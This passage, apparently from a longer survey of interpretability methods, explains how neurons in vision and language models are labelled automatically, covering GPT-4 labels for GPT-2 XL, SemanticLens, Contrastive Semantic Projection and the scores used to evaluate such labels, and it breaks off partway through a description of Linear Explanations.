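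Showing the weakest samples takes little extra computation because the ranking already contains them. But researchers must record activations before negative values become zero, as Borowski and colleagues did. Hesse and colleagues point out that Oikarinen and Weng used the values after that step, so their method cannot distinguish images that suppress a neuron from images that merely fail to activate it. Weak samples can be as confusing as strong ones. Hesse and colleagues picked three matching patches out of eight for their illustrations, and the full sets showed several concepts. In models that also use negative activations, such as Llama, the lowest-ranked samples may show a second concept that the neuron detects rather than one that suppresses it.

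More samples of any kind still show only what accompanies an activation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) attributes many of the method's problems to this limitation. To find out whether a concept causes the activation, researchers have to add it to an input or remove it. This is difficult with photographs, because whatever replaces a removed object may also affect the neuron.

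## Written labels from top text excerpts: the neurons of GPT-2 XL

Reading several lists of examples for one neuron takes time, and even a small language model has far too many neurons for people to describe by hand. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used GPT-4, the company's best model at the time, to label all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-2 XL is a 2019 model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Both models are now out of date, but most later methods for labelling neurons in language models follow the same procedure.

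### Writing a label and predicting from it

According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), Bills and colleagues ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from GPT-2 XL's training data through the model. For each neuron, they picked the five excerpts with the highest activation on any single token. They converted the activations to a scale from 0 to 10 and gave GPT-4 the excerpts with each token listed next to its number. GPT-4 then wrote a short label, such as "days of the week".

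To test the label, they gave it to GPT-4 again, this time with new excerpts and no activations. GPT-4 had to predict from the label alone how strongly the neuron would activate on each token. The label's score is the correlation between the predictions $s_t$ and the real activations $a_t$ over all tokens $t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(s_t - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}}.$$

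The bars stand for averages, and a perfect label would score 1.

Here is a short excerpt with invented numbers for a neuron that responds to days of the week:

| | We | met | on | Monday | in | May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "days of the week" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "days and months" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 6 |

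The label "days of the week" scores 0.98. For "days and months", the numerator is 60 and the sums of squares are 80 and 79.5, so the score is $60/\sqrt{80 \times 79.5} \approx 0.75$. Its score is lower only because of the word "May". If the excerpt ended at "Monday", the two labels would score the same, since multiplying all the predictions by the same positive number does not change a correlation.

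Bills and colleagues also had a more demanding score, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, call the gold standard. It replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones while GPT-2 XL is running and measures how much the model's output changes:

$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\,[D(m_s(x),\, m(x))]}{\mathbb{E}_x\,[D(m_\mu(x),\, m(x))]}.$$

Here $m(x)$ is the model's normal output for text $x$, a set of probabilities for the next token at each position. $m_s(x)$ is the output when the neuron's activations are replaced with the predicted ones, $m_\mu(x)$ is the output when the neuron always has its average activation, and $D$ measures how far apart two outputs are. The score is 1 if the predicted activations leave the output unchanged and 0 if they do no better than the average. Because this score takes a lot of computation, Bills and colleagues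 mostly relied on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. A label might also help GPT-4 in some way that a human reader could not follow, so they confirmed that people preferred the labels with higher scores.

### What the 1.7% refers to

Most labels were poor. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) reports an average score of 0.15, with scores falling towards the later layers. OpenAI's summary of the study reports more than 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) puts the number at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total.

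The figure people now quote is 1.7%, or about 5,200 neurons. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, for example, gives it as the share that Cammarata managed to interpret in 2023, but leaves out the score threshold. The threshold was probably about 0.7, since Atkinson and Feucht note that a score of 0.718 was higher than the scores of roughly 98.5% of neurons. It can't have been 0.8, because too few neurons scored that high. Even at a correlation of 0.7, the predictions leave about half of the variance in the activations unexplained ($1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$).

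Neurons in the other 98.3% may still have a clear meaning, because a low score can also result from a poor label or poor predictions. OpenAI's researchers saw signs of this in 2023. Labels written by people scored higher than GPT-4's, although they were low too, and scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its label using the neuron's activations on them. In a 2026 reassessment with a different standard, Cammarata found one main meaning in about 70% of a sample of 500 neurons.

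The high-scoring neurons were mostly in the early layers, and OpenAI describes most of them as not very interesting. To find more interesting ones, the researchers compared GPT-4's labels with a lookup table that stores a neuron's average activation for each token. If a neuron only responds to certain words, the table predicts its activations well and a label adds little. Using this comparison, they found neurons that depend on context, including some that respond to similes.

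They also looked for directions in activation space that were easier to label than single neurons. They began with a random direction, had GPT-4 label it, adjusted the direction so that its activations fitted GPT-4's predictions more closely, and repeated. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Because the procedure selects directions for a high score, the gap is better evidence of what scores well than of how GPT-2 XL works.

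Lee and colleagues suspected that some of the failures came from the format of the excerpts, since a long list of tokens and numbers was hard for GPT-4 to read. They tried showing the plain text followed by a list of the strongly activating tokens, which used fewer than half as many tokens. When the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the labels, the average score on random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4 it hardly changed (0.121 and 0.124), so a more readable format helps a weak model but does not solve the main problem.

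### Top excerpts, random text and the audit

The published scores come from ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random, according to Huang and colleagues. Scores on random text alone were lower. One reason is that neurons activate rarely, so a few random excerpts may contain almost nothing to predict. Another is that many neurons are polysemantic, and a label for the strongest concept can't be used to predict activations for the others. Bills and colleagues reported scores on the mixed text partly to see how well the method would work if polysemanticity were no longer a problem.

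The mixture has a blind spot, which Huang and colleagues illustrate with a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". The top excerpts all contain "2000", so the label predicts them perfectly. The mistake shows up only if one of the five random excerpts happens to contain "2001". If a fraction $p$ of all excerpts do, the probability is

$$1 - (1-p)^5 \approx 5p.$$

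If one excerpt in 10,000 were of this kind, the test would catch the mistake about once in 2,000 attempts. EleutherAI, a research group that develops a rival scoring method, makes the same criticism using a feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but this hardly lowers its score when the score is based on predicted activations.

Huang and colleagues therefore tested 300 of the labels with scores of at least 0.8 on sentences chosen to expose such mistakes. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and put them in sentences. The researchers also searched a large body of text for other text that activated each neuron. On average, a neuron activated on 64% of the examples that fitted its label (the label's precision), and 50% of the examples that activated it fitted the label (the label's recall). For instance, the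 "days of the week" neuron activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

This standard is strict, because any activation above zero counted, however weak, while OpenAI claimed only that a label with a score of 0.8 covers most of a neuron's strongest activations. Among the 300 labels, those with higher scores did no better in the audit. This counts less against the scores than it may seem to, because all of them were between 0.8 and 1, and a comparison with labels that scored 0.2 might have given a very different result.

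The audit also included a causal test. GPT-2 XL can correctly complete "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron labelled "years" carries the year, then replacing its activation with the one it has for another year should change the answer to match. Huang and colleagues found no evidence that the neurons had this kind of effect. The labels could still correctly describe what activates the neurons. Changing one neuron would also have no effect if the network spreads the year over many neurons, and Huang and colleagues think the important structure is probably distributed.

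### Which excerpts to show

Bills and colleagues chose the top five excerpts because these gave the best scores. According to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*, including weaker activations made the scores worse. But half of the test excerpts also came from the top of the ranking, so the test favoured labels that fitted those excerpts. A test on moderate activations might have led to a different choice.

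Later methods use excerpts from further down the ranking. The MaxAct* baseline draws 15 samples from the top 1,000 and has only about a 7% chance of including any of the top five, so its labels are based on almost entirely different excerpts from the 2023 labels. For most neurons, however, the top 1,000 samples still cover only a small part of the activation range. Paulo and colleagues instead sampled from the whole range. According to Neuronpedia, EleutherAI's scoring method also tests labels on activating excerpts from different levels of the range, so a label that fits only the strongest ones should score lower.

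Weak activations vastly outnumber strong ones, so a simple random sample of the range would contain few strong examples. *Circuit Insights* corrects for this when it labels transcoder features. It divides the activations into 20 bins by strength and gives every activation in a bin with $n_b$ members the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{n_b^{0.9}}.$$

A bin with 10,000 weak activations then has a total weight of $10{,}000^{0.1} \approx 2.5$, and a bin with ten strong ones has $10^{0.1} \approx 1.3$. The first bin is a thousand times larger but supplies only about twice as many samples. *Circuit Insights* draws 100 samples this way, but accepts that using the top-ranked examples is sensible for MLP neurons, whose weaker activations are often noisy.

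### Labels from weights and effects

The excerpts show only what activates a neuron, however researchers choose them. OpenAI's summary gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might cause the model to capitalize the next word, or it might help count sentences, and the excerpts would look the same in both cases.

A neuron's weights contain some of the missing information. When an MLP neuron activates, it adds a fixed list of numbers $w$, multiplied by the activation, to the model's running record of the text. The model's last step uses a matrix $U$ to turn that record into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying the two directly,

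$$z = wU,$$

shows which next tokens the neuron makes more or less likely, at least if later layers don't interfere. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) gave a language model both kinds of evidence, the top inputs and the tokens from this projection. The combination produced better labels than either source did alone, as Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) report in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*.

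*Circuit Insights* goes further with WeightLens, which uses neither a probe dataset nor a language model to write the labels. It looks for tokens with unusually strong connections to a transcoder feature, either directly or through features in earlier layers. It then runs each candidate through the model and keeps only those that activate the feature. The resulting word lists were at least as good as existing labels for features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context, but the weights alone can be misleading for features that depend on context.

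A companion method, CircuitLens, handles those features by calculating which earlier tokens in each excerpt contributed to the activation and hiding the rest, so the language model that writes the label receives only the relevant words. It can also mark the later tokens that the feature helped to produce. Without such help, *Circuit Insights* notes, labels are often as vague as "variety of words on variety of topics".

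Avrahamy and colleagues tackled polysemantic neurons by splitting up their weights. Their method, ROTATE, rests on an observation about neurons already known to stand for a single concept. These tend to affect a few tokens strongly and most tokens hardly at all, a pattern that statisticians measure as high kurtosis. The typical single-concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in one model and 95% in another. ROTATE therefore searches for a direction $v$ that is close to the neuron's weights $w$ but has a higher kurtosis, by minimising

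$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda \log\bigl(1 + \mathrm{Kurt}(vU)\bigr) + 1 - \frac{w \cdot v}{\|w\|\,\|v\|}.$$

The first term rewards high kurtosis, the rest penalises moving away from $w$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. After finding one direction, the method hides the tokens that stood out in it and searches again. It does this 50 times for each set of weights. A language model labels the directions and then combines the labels into a description of the neuron.

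Avrahamy and colleagues compared ROTATE's descriptions with others for 150 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The language model Gemini-3-Flash judged which description better explained a text that activated the neuron. ROTATE won 63–69% of the comparisons with Choi and colleagues' labels, which come from top excerpts, on texts ranked between 100 and 500. It nearly tied with labels that combined top inputs with the vocabulary projection on the 100 texts that activated the neuron most, and was clearly ahead on texts that activated it moderately. Labels from top examples seem to lose most of their advantage a few hundred places down the ranking.

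But the comparison doesn't cleanly separate weights from inputs. ROTATE finds its directions without any data, but the language model that labelled them was also given texts that activated them. The judge was given only texts that activated the neuron, so a description assembled from dozens of directions could mention many concepts without being penalised for those that don't activate the neuron. In a separate test, Avrahamy and colleagues checked whether the concept described by each direction's label activated the neuron more than unrelated text did. It did for 71% of the labels in one layer of Llama, but for only 46–58% in the other three layers they tested, two of them in Gemma 2.

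### The same scores from untrained networks

Even an accurate label may describe something the network never learned. In a control experiment, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights and had a language model label the features. On average, these labels scored about as well as labels for features from trained models.

One proposed explanation is that the structure comes from the text. Language consists of many distinct elements, few of which occur at once, and a random network may largely preserve that pattern. Even without training, a feature can activate whenever the word "river" appears, because the model receives the same input for that word every time. The label "the word 'river'" is correct for such a feature, and its high score is justified.

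The experiment does not show that features in trained models are artefacts. Some clearly come from learned computation, but averaging scores over thousands of features can hide this. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that a method has uncovered what a network learned, unless the same method scores much lower on a random network. The lookup table from 2023 could help check single neurons, because a label that predicts activations much better than the table does must describe more than individual words.

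## Turning reference images into searchable vectors: SemanticLens

Written labels are hard to search. Someone checking whether a network has a neuron for watermarks could easily miss one labelled "text on pictures". *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, August 2025) therefore turns each neuron's reference images into a vector, a list of numbers that a computer can compare with other vectors. Fraunhofer HHI, the Berlin institute behind the method, has a live demo.

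### One vector per neuron

The vectors come from a second network of a type called CLIP. Such networks learn from captioned images to give a picture and a matching text similar vectors, so a photograph of a dog ends up close to the words "a dog". SemanticLens uses a CLIP model in four steps:

1. Rank the probe dataset by the neuron's activation, averaged over all positions, and keep the top 30 images.
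2. Calculate a heat map of what contributed to the neuron's activation in each image, and crop the image to the area where the map exceeds 1% of its highest value.
3. Run each crop through the CLIP model to get its vector.
4. Average the vectors.

If $\mathcal{E}_k$ is the set of crops for neuron $k$ and $\mathcal{F}$ is the CLIP model, the neuron's vector is

$$\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_k|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{E}_k} \mathcal{F}(x).$$

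Relevance propagation produces the heat maps in step 2 but doesn't affect which images rank highest. So filter 361, one of the watermark filters in VGG-16, would probably get a vector representing spider webs and whiskers rather than written characters.

Dreyer and colleagues had no version of the heat maps for vision transformers, so they enlarged the map of the neuron's own activations and used that to crop the image. This method is rougher because attention can bring in information from elsewhere in the image, and the crop may leave out whatever caused the activation. Neurons in these networks can also have strongly negative activations, so they gave each neuron a second vector for its lowest activations.

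To search for a concept, one runs a text or an example image through the same CLIP model and looks for the neuron with the most similar vector:

$$\vartheta^{*} = \underset{\vartheta \in \mathcal{V}}{\arg\max}\ \bigl\{ s(\vartheta_{\text{probe}}, \vartheta) - s(\vartheta_{0}, \vartheta) \bigr\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{V}$ contains the vectors of all the neurons, $\vartheta_{\text{probe}}$ is the vector of the query, and $s$ is the cosine similarity. The vector $\vartheta_0$ belongs to an empty query, such as "an image of" with nothing after it. Suppose "an image of a watermark" has a similarity of 0.27 to neuron A and 0.25 to neuron B, and the empty query has similarities of 0.24 and 0.19. The differences are 0.03 and 0.06, so B ranks first, because most of A's similarity came from the words "an image of".

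### Searching, labelling and comparing networks

Dreyer and colleagues mainly studied ResNet50v2, a ResNet-50 trained for longer. A search for "person" returned one neuron for hijabs and another for dark skin, and the network used the dark-skin neuron to recognise steel drums. Other searches found neurons for watermarks, bioluminescence and harbours that look like Hamburg's. Achtibat and colleagues had found their watermark filters by investigating an odd heat map, whereas Dreyer and colleagues could find theirs by searching for the word.

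Labelling uses the same search with a fixed list of concepts. Each neuron gets the concept that fits it best, or no label if that concept's score is below a threshold. The most common labels among the 2,048 neurons in the last layer were "dog" (146 neurons), "insect" (34), "food" (32) and "bird" (31). More than a hundred of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are dog breeds, which makes the high count for "dog" less surprising. Earlier layers had more neurons labelled with colours and textures.

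A list can also reveal gaps. No neuron matched Angus or Hereford, two breeds of cattle, and Dreyer and colleagues suggest that more training images of them might help. But a missing match may not be a gap in the network, which could represent a breed across several neurons, or the CLIP model might represent the breed too poorly to match it.

Because the vectors don't depend on the network they describe, they also make it possible to compare two networks. For each neuron in network $\mathcal{M}$, one finds the most similar neuron in network $\mathcal{N}$ and averages the similarities:

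$$S_{\mathcal{M} \to \mathcal{N}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{V}_{\mathcal{M}}|} \sum_{\vartheta \in \mathcal{V}_{\mathcal{M}}} \max_{\vartheta' \in \mathcal{V}_{\mathcal{N}}} s(\vartheta, \vartheta').$$

The result depends on the direction of the comparison. If $\mathcal{M}$ has only dog neurons and $\mathcal{N}$ has the same ones plus some for cars, every neuron in $\mathcal{M}$ has a match in $\mathcal{N}$, but the car neurons in $\mathcal{N}$ have no match in $\mathcal{M}$. In a comparison of individual neurons, the ordinary ResNet-50 had one for mop-like textures that helped it recognise both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a corded white coat, while ResNet50v2 had a separate neuron for the Komondor.

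Neurons with similar vectors can still have different roles. Dreyer and colleagues point out that CLIP may give similar vectors to the stripes of a zebra and those of a striped fish, even though the two play very different roles in a network that has to distinguish the animals. The four button filters in VGG-16 would cause the same problem.

### Neurons that no expected concept accounts for

The neurons without a label may be the most interesting ones. For the class "ox", Dreyer and colleagues listed concepts such as horns, hooves, ploughing and grassland, and used relevance to select the neurons that mattered for the class. Some of these matched nothing on the list. When the researchers looked at the images, they found neurons for Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which often appear in ImageNet's pictures of oxen. The watermark neuron was also relevant for "safe", as in VGG-16.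 (The paper gives the neuron for Indian people the number 179, and elsewhere says that neuron 179 responds to long fur on grass. Either one number is a misprint or the neuron is less tidy than both descriptions suggest.)

SemanticLens then tested whether these concepts affected the output, using generated pictures without oxen. Pictures showing only an Indian person, a palm tree or a cart scored lower for "ox" than a random ox photograph more than 98% of the time. With all three together, this share fell to 91%, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of the pictures. An audit of 26 more classes found that every class had relevant neurons for background or misleading concepts, such as snow for "shovel".

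Deleting such neurons doesn't necessarily fix the network. In a VGG-16 trained to recognise melanoma, Dreyer and colleagues removed 40 of the 512 neurons in the second-to-last layer because their labels concerned plasters, rulers, red skin and the like. Accuracy on clean images improved slightly. But adding a red tint to pictures without melanoma still reduced accuracy by more than 20%, so other neurons evidently carried the same information. Only retraining with artefacts pasted into random images made the network much less sensitive to them.

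### How good the labels are

Dreyer and colleagues compared SemanticLens with two other labelling methods on 200 neurons from the last feature layer of each of five networks. INVERT needs images that people have annotated, while CLIP-Dissect has a CLIP model annotate them. The score is based on how strongly generated pictures of the labelled concept activate the neuron, from 0 for the worst label on the list to 1 for the best. These are the results for two of the networks, with labels from three lists:

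| Network | Method | Objects and their parts (Paco) | Broden | ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50v2 | Random label | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| | INVERT | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| | CLIP-Dissect | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| | SemanticLens | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| VGG16 | Random label | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| | INVERT | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| | CLIP-Dissect | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| | SemanticLens | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

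SemanticLens had the highest score on the Paco list in four of the five networks, probably because cropping helps with small things such as the handle of a mug. Its lead was small, though, and CLIP-Dissect scored higher on Broden in all five. Averaged over all networks and lists, the best version of CLIP-Dissect scored 0.588 and the best version of SemanticLens 0.542. The other uses of its vectors are a stronger reason to choose SemanticLens than the quality of its labels.

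The ranking method hardly mattered. Average activation scored 0.542 and maximum activation 0.537, with standard errors of about 0.03. The wording of the text made more difference. A bare concept name scored 0.497, while "photograph of a" followed by the name scored 0.542. The choice of CLIP model mattered about as much as the wording.

For the two ResNets tested, labels improved as SemanticLens used more images per neuron, levelling off at 15 to 20. For the VGG networks, more images made the labels worse when images were ranked by maximum activation, but scores stayed fairly stable when they were ranked by average activation. Dreyer and colleagues suspect that the top images of VGG neurons are more mixed. Averaging summarises a mixture poorly, because a neuron for cars and vegetables gets a vector somewhere between the two, where there may be no sensible label. To detect such neurons, they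 split each neuron's crops into two clusters and measure the distance between the clusters' average vectors. This distance agreed fairly well with people's judgements of whether a neuron had one theme or several.

### What averaging cannot remove

Averaging works well against background that changes from image to image, but it does nothing about a feature that keeps appearing beside the concept. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to cartons. Cats like to sit in cartons, so many of the top images show cats, and the neuron may be labeled "cat". Cropping helps little when the cat is inside the carton.

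A simple model shows why. Suppose the vector of the $k$-th top image is

$$\phi(x_k^{+}) = \alpha_k\, c + \beta_k\, f + \epsilon_k,$$

where $c$ is the direction for the concept (carton), $f$ the direction for its companion (cat), and $\epsilon_k$ everything peculiar to that picture. Over many pictures the $\epsilon_k$ roughly cancel, and the average is $\bar\alpha c + \bar\beta f$. Using more images doesn't reduce $\bar\beta$ if the cats keep coming.

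The remedy, which Bouanani and colleagues proposed in April 2026, is to find pictures of cats without cartons. (Four of them had also worked on SemanticLens.) For each top image, they take the most similar image, according to a CLIP model, among those that activate the neuron less than average. They call this the contrastive image, $x_k^{-}$. Then they subtract what the two have in common:

$$v_k = \phi(x_k^{+}) - \gamma\, \langle \phi(x_k^{+}), \phi(x_k^{-}) \rangle\, \phi(x_k^{-}).$$

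All the vectors $\phi$ have length 1, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the subtraction, from 0 (none) to 1 (full).

In a two-dimensional example, the first coordinate stands for cartons and the second for cats. A cat in a carton might have the vector (0.6, 0.8), and a cat on a sofa (0, 1). SemanticLens would choose "cat", since 0.8 is more than 0.6. The inner product of the two vectors is 0.8, so full subtraction gives (0.6, 0.8) − 0.8 × (0, 1) = (0.6, 0), and the label becomes "carton". Half subtraction gives (0.6, 0.4), which also changes the label here. Finally, the method adds up the adjusted vectors of all the pairs, giving more weight to images that activate the neuron more strongly.

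FALCON, a method from 2023, had already used contrastive images. It produced labels for both sets of images and deleted the labels they shared, but only about 20% of neurons met its criteria for an explanation.

### Results on natural images

Bouanani and colleagues tested 200 neurons or features from each of two ResNets and two sparse autoencoders trained on a CLIP model. They generated pictures from each label and measured the neuron's average activation on them as a percentage of its highest activation on real images. The first three columns of results use the same list of labels. The last column adds labels that a vision-language model (one that can describe pictures) generated from the top images and the contrastive images.

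| Neurons or features | SemanticLens | CLIP-Dissect | Full subtraction | Full subtraction, added labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 28.2% | 31.1% | 34.4% | 41.2% |
| ResNet101 | 35.3% | 36.2% | 37.1% | 41.7% |
| Autoencoder, top-k | 50.4% | 53.2% | 57.2% | 62.0% |
| Autoencoder, standard | 29.0% | 33.4% | 34.7% | 35.3% |

Contrastive Semantic Projection improves on SemanticLens clearly for three of the four sets and slightly for ResNet101. One autoencoder feature had spiders in nearly all of its top images. The older methods labelled it "spider" or "garden spider", while Contrastive Semantic Projection labelled it "spider web". The fifth-ranked image, a web with no spider, supports that label.

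The pairing seems essential. When Bouanani and colleagues simply subtracted the average vector of the contrastive images from that of the top images, the score on ResNet50 was 28.4%, hardly better than SemanticLens's. Going from 30 to 100 images per neuron also reduced the new method's score on ResNet50 less (from 34.4% to 32.9%) than SemanticLens's (from 28.2% to 24.2%).

These scores are higher for labels that activate the neuron strongly. Bouanani and colleagues also measured how well a label predicted activations across a set of real images. On that test, Oikarinen and Weng's linear explanations did best, with an average correlation of 0.276, against 0.242 for full subtraction and 0.233 for SemanticLens. That makes sense, since linear explanations are fitted to the whole range of activations, while the other two methods start from the top 30 images.

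Subtraction can also remove too much. For a feature that responds to elephants, the contrastive images showed other animals in similar landscapes. Full subtraction removed most of what elephants share with other animals, and the feature got the label "elephant tree", a plant. Half subtraction restored "African elephant". Over-subtraction is harder to correct when a neuron responds only to two things together. If a neuron responds to grass only near animals, its contrastive images may be empty lawns, and subtracting them would leave "animals", which is as wrong as "grass".

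### Results on skin lesions

Subtraction is risky for photographs of skin lesions because they look much more alike than the pictures in ImageNet. Bouanani and colleagues tested 64 sparse autoencoder features from a CLIP model for dermatology, using 16 pairs of images for each feature. The average similarity between the top images and the contrastive images was 0.96. For a single pair with that similarity, full subtraction leaves only $\sqrt{1 - 0.96^2} = 0.28$ of the vector's original length, and what remains may be mostly incidental detail.

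Image generators weren't available for this kind of picture, so the score is the correlation between a feature's activations and a second dermatology model's estimate of how well the label fits each image:

| Method | Eight diagnoses as labels | Added labels from top and contrastive images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.215 | 0.229 |
| SemanticLens | 0.183 | 0.200 |
| Full subtraction | 0.122 | 0.216 |
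| Half subtraction | 0.167 | 0.253 |

Both forms of subtraction did worse than SemanticLens when the only labels to choose from were the diagnoses. Half subtraction did best after GPT-5.2 suggested more specific labels, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect could be due to chance because the standard errors were above 0.02. Bouanani and colleagues have no principled way to choose the strength in advance, and the best value depends on the images. It was close to full subtraction for ImageNet and about half for skin images.

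In one successful case, Contrastive Semantic Projection labelled a feature "longitudinal nail streaks", where several other methods chose "trichoscopic close-up", after the imaging technique visible in the feature's top images. The contrastive images had been taken in the same way, so the technique could not explain the difference in activation.

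## Which labelling method is best: scores and crowd studies compared

Which labelling method comes out best often depends on the score used, as it did for Contrastive Semantic Projection and linear explanations. Choosing between methods requires first deciding what a good label should do. The usual check is whether the label fits the images that activate the neuron most, but labels that are much too broad can easily pass it.

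### Recall without precision

Suppose a neuron activates on 100 images in a collection of 10,000, and all 100 show dogs. The collection has 120 images of dogs and 2,000 images of animals, including the dogs. We can treat a label as a prediction that the neuron will activate on every image that fits the label. The label's recall is the share of images activating the neuron that fit the label, and its precision is the share of images fitting the label that activate the neuron.

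The label "dog" fits all 100 activating images, so its recall is 1. It also fits 20 dogs that don't activate the neuron, so its precision is 100/120, or 0.83. The label "animal" has a recall of 1 as well, but its precision is only 100/2,000, or 0.05. A person looking at the neuron's top samples sees nothing but dogs, and every dog is an animal. The 1,900 other animals that make "animal" a bad label are further down the ranking. A check against top samples therefore measures recall alone. (What Zhou, Khosla and colleagues called a unit's "precision" is recall in these terms.)

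Labels can also be too narrow. If the collection has 20 poodles and all of them activate the neuron, "poodle" has perfect precision but misses 80 of the 100 activating images. The table compares the three labels, assuming that the activation is always either 1 or 0:

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation | Difference in average activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poodle | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.99 |
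| Dog | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Animal | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The last column gives the neuron's average activation on images that fit the label minus its average on all other images. This difference and precision rank "poodle" first, and recall doesn't distinguish "dog" from "animal". Only IoU, the overlap score from Network Dissection, and correlation rank "dog" clearly first.

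### Sanity checks for scores

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, showed that the evaluations in 19 earlier studies all have the same form. One list of numbers, $a$, holds the neuron's activation on each input. Another, $c$, records how well the label fits each input. Every score is some function of the two lists. Recall and precision, for example, are

$$\text{recall} = \frac{B(a) \cdot B(c)}{\|B(a)\|_1}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{B(a) \cdot B(c)}{\|B(c)\|_1},$$

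where $B$ turns high values into 1 and the rest into 0, the dot counts the inputs with a 1 in both lists, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ counts the ones in a single list.

Evaluations of labelling methods differ in only four choices: the score, the source of $c$ (human raters, an annotated dataset or another model), the unit of comparison (whole images, pixels or tokens), and the probe dataset. For example, the correlation score for text neurons takes $c$ from GPT-4's predictions for each token.

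Oikarinen and colleagues then tested 18 scores by damaging correct labels. In the missing labels test, they removed each positive entry in $c$ with probability one half, which imitates a label that is too narrow. In the extra labels test, they added positive entries at random until there were about twice as many, which imitates a label that is too broad. A sound score should fall in both tests. If we remove half of the "dog" entries in the example, recall drops to about 0.5 but precision stays near 0.83. If we instead double the original entries, recall stays at 1 and precision drops to 0.42.

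They ran both tests on real neurons in eight settings, with image and language models, and on idealised neurons that match a concept perfectly. A score passed if it fell noticeably (by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1) for over 90% of neurons in every test. The table shows how often some of the scores fell for real neurons:

| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
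| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Difference in average activation | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| Correlation, top and random samples | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, all samples | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |

Inverse AUC is the probability that an image that fits the label activates the neuron more than one that doesn't. Ordinary AUC measures how well the label can be used to pick out the images that activate the neuron, which is similar to what people do in the two-image test. Ordinary AUC failed the extra labels test.

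Five scores passed: correlation, IoU, cosine similarity, AUPRC (the area under a curve of precision against recall), and F1, which combines precision and recall. Correlation failed, however, when Oikarinen and colleagues calculated it from a mix of top-activating and random samples, as OpenAI had done for GPT-2 XL. Oversampling the top-activating samples makes correlation behave more like recall, which helps explain why so many of OpenAI's high-scoring labels did badly in the later audit.

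Most of the failures come from rare concepts. In the dog example, a label that fits none of the 10,000 images has an accuracy of 99%, because it correctly predicts that the neuron won't activate on 9,900 of them. For idealised neurons that activated on more than a tenth of the inputs, every score except recall passed the extra labels test. But many real neurons activate much less often, and sparse autoencoders are designed to produce features that rarely activate.

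A score can pass both tests and still be poor, since even a tiny drop counts. Random damage is also unlike the mistakes that labelling methods make, although the extra labels test gave nearly the same results with real broader categories. A harder test used neurons whose meaning is known, such as those in a classifier's last layer, which each stand for one class. Oikarinen and colleagues checked whether each score ranked correct pairs of neuron and label above incorrect ones, with 1 being a perfect ranking. Correlation did best at 0.877, ahead of cosine similarity (0.867), AUPRC (0.841), IoU (0.814) and recall (0.672). Cosine similarity also depends heavily on a neuron's average activation, so correlation is the safer choice.

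### How Linear Explanations works

A labelling method can optimise directly for a high correlation across all images. Oikarinen and Weng did something close to this in 2024 with Linear Explanations, which describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. One explanation begins "2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled".

The method first estimates how likely each concept is to be present in each image. The estimates can come from human labels or from SigLIP, a model that compares pictures with texts, as CLIP does. SigLIP gives a similarity rather than a probability, so Oikarinen and Weng convert it:

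$$P(c \mid x) = \sigma\big(\alpha\, E_T(c) \cdot E_I(x) + \alpha b\big).$$

$E_T(c)$ and $E_I(x)$ are SigLIP's vectors for the concept and the image, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constants $\alpha$ and $b$ are chosen so that the results match the known categories of ImageNet photographs as closely as possible.

Next comes a regression. If $P$ is the table of probabilities and $q$ the list of the neuron's activations, the method looks for the weights $w$ that minimise

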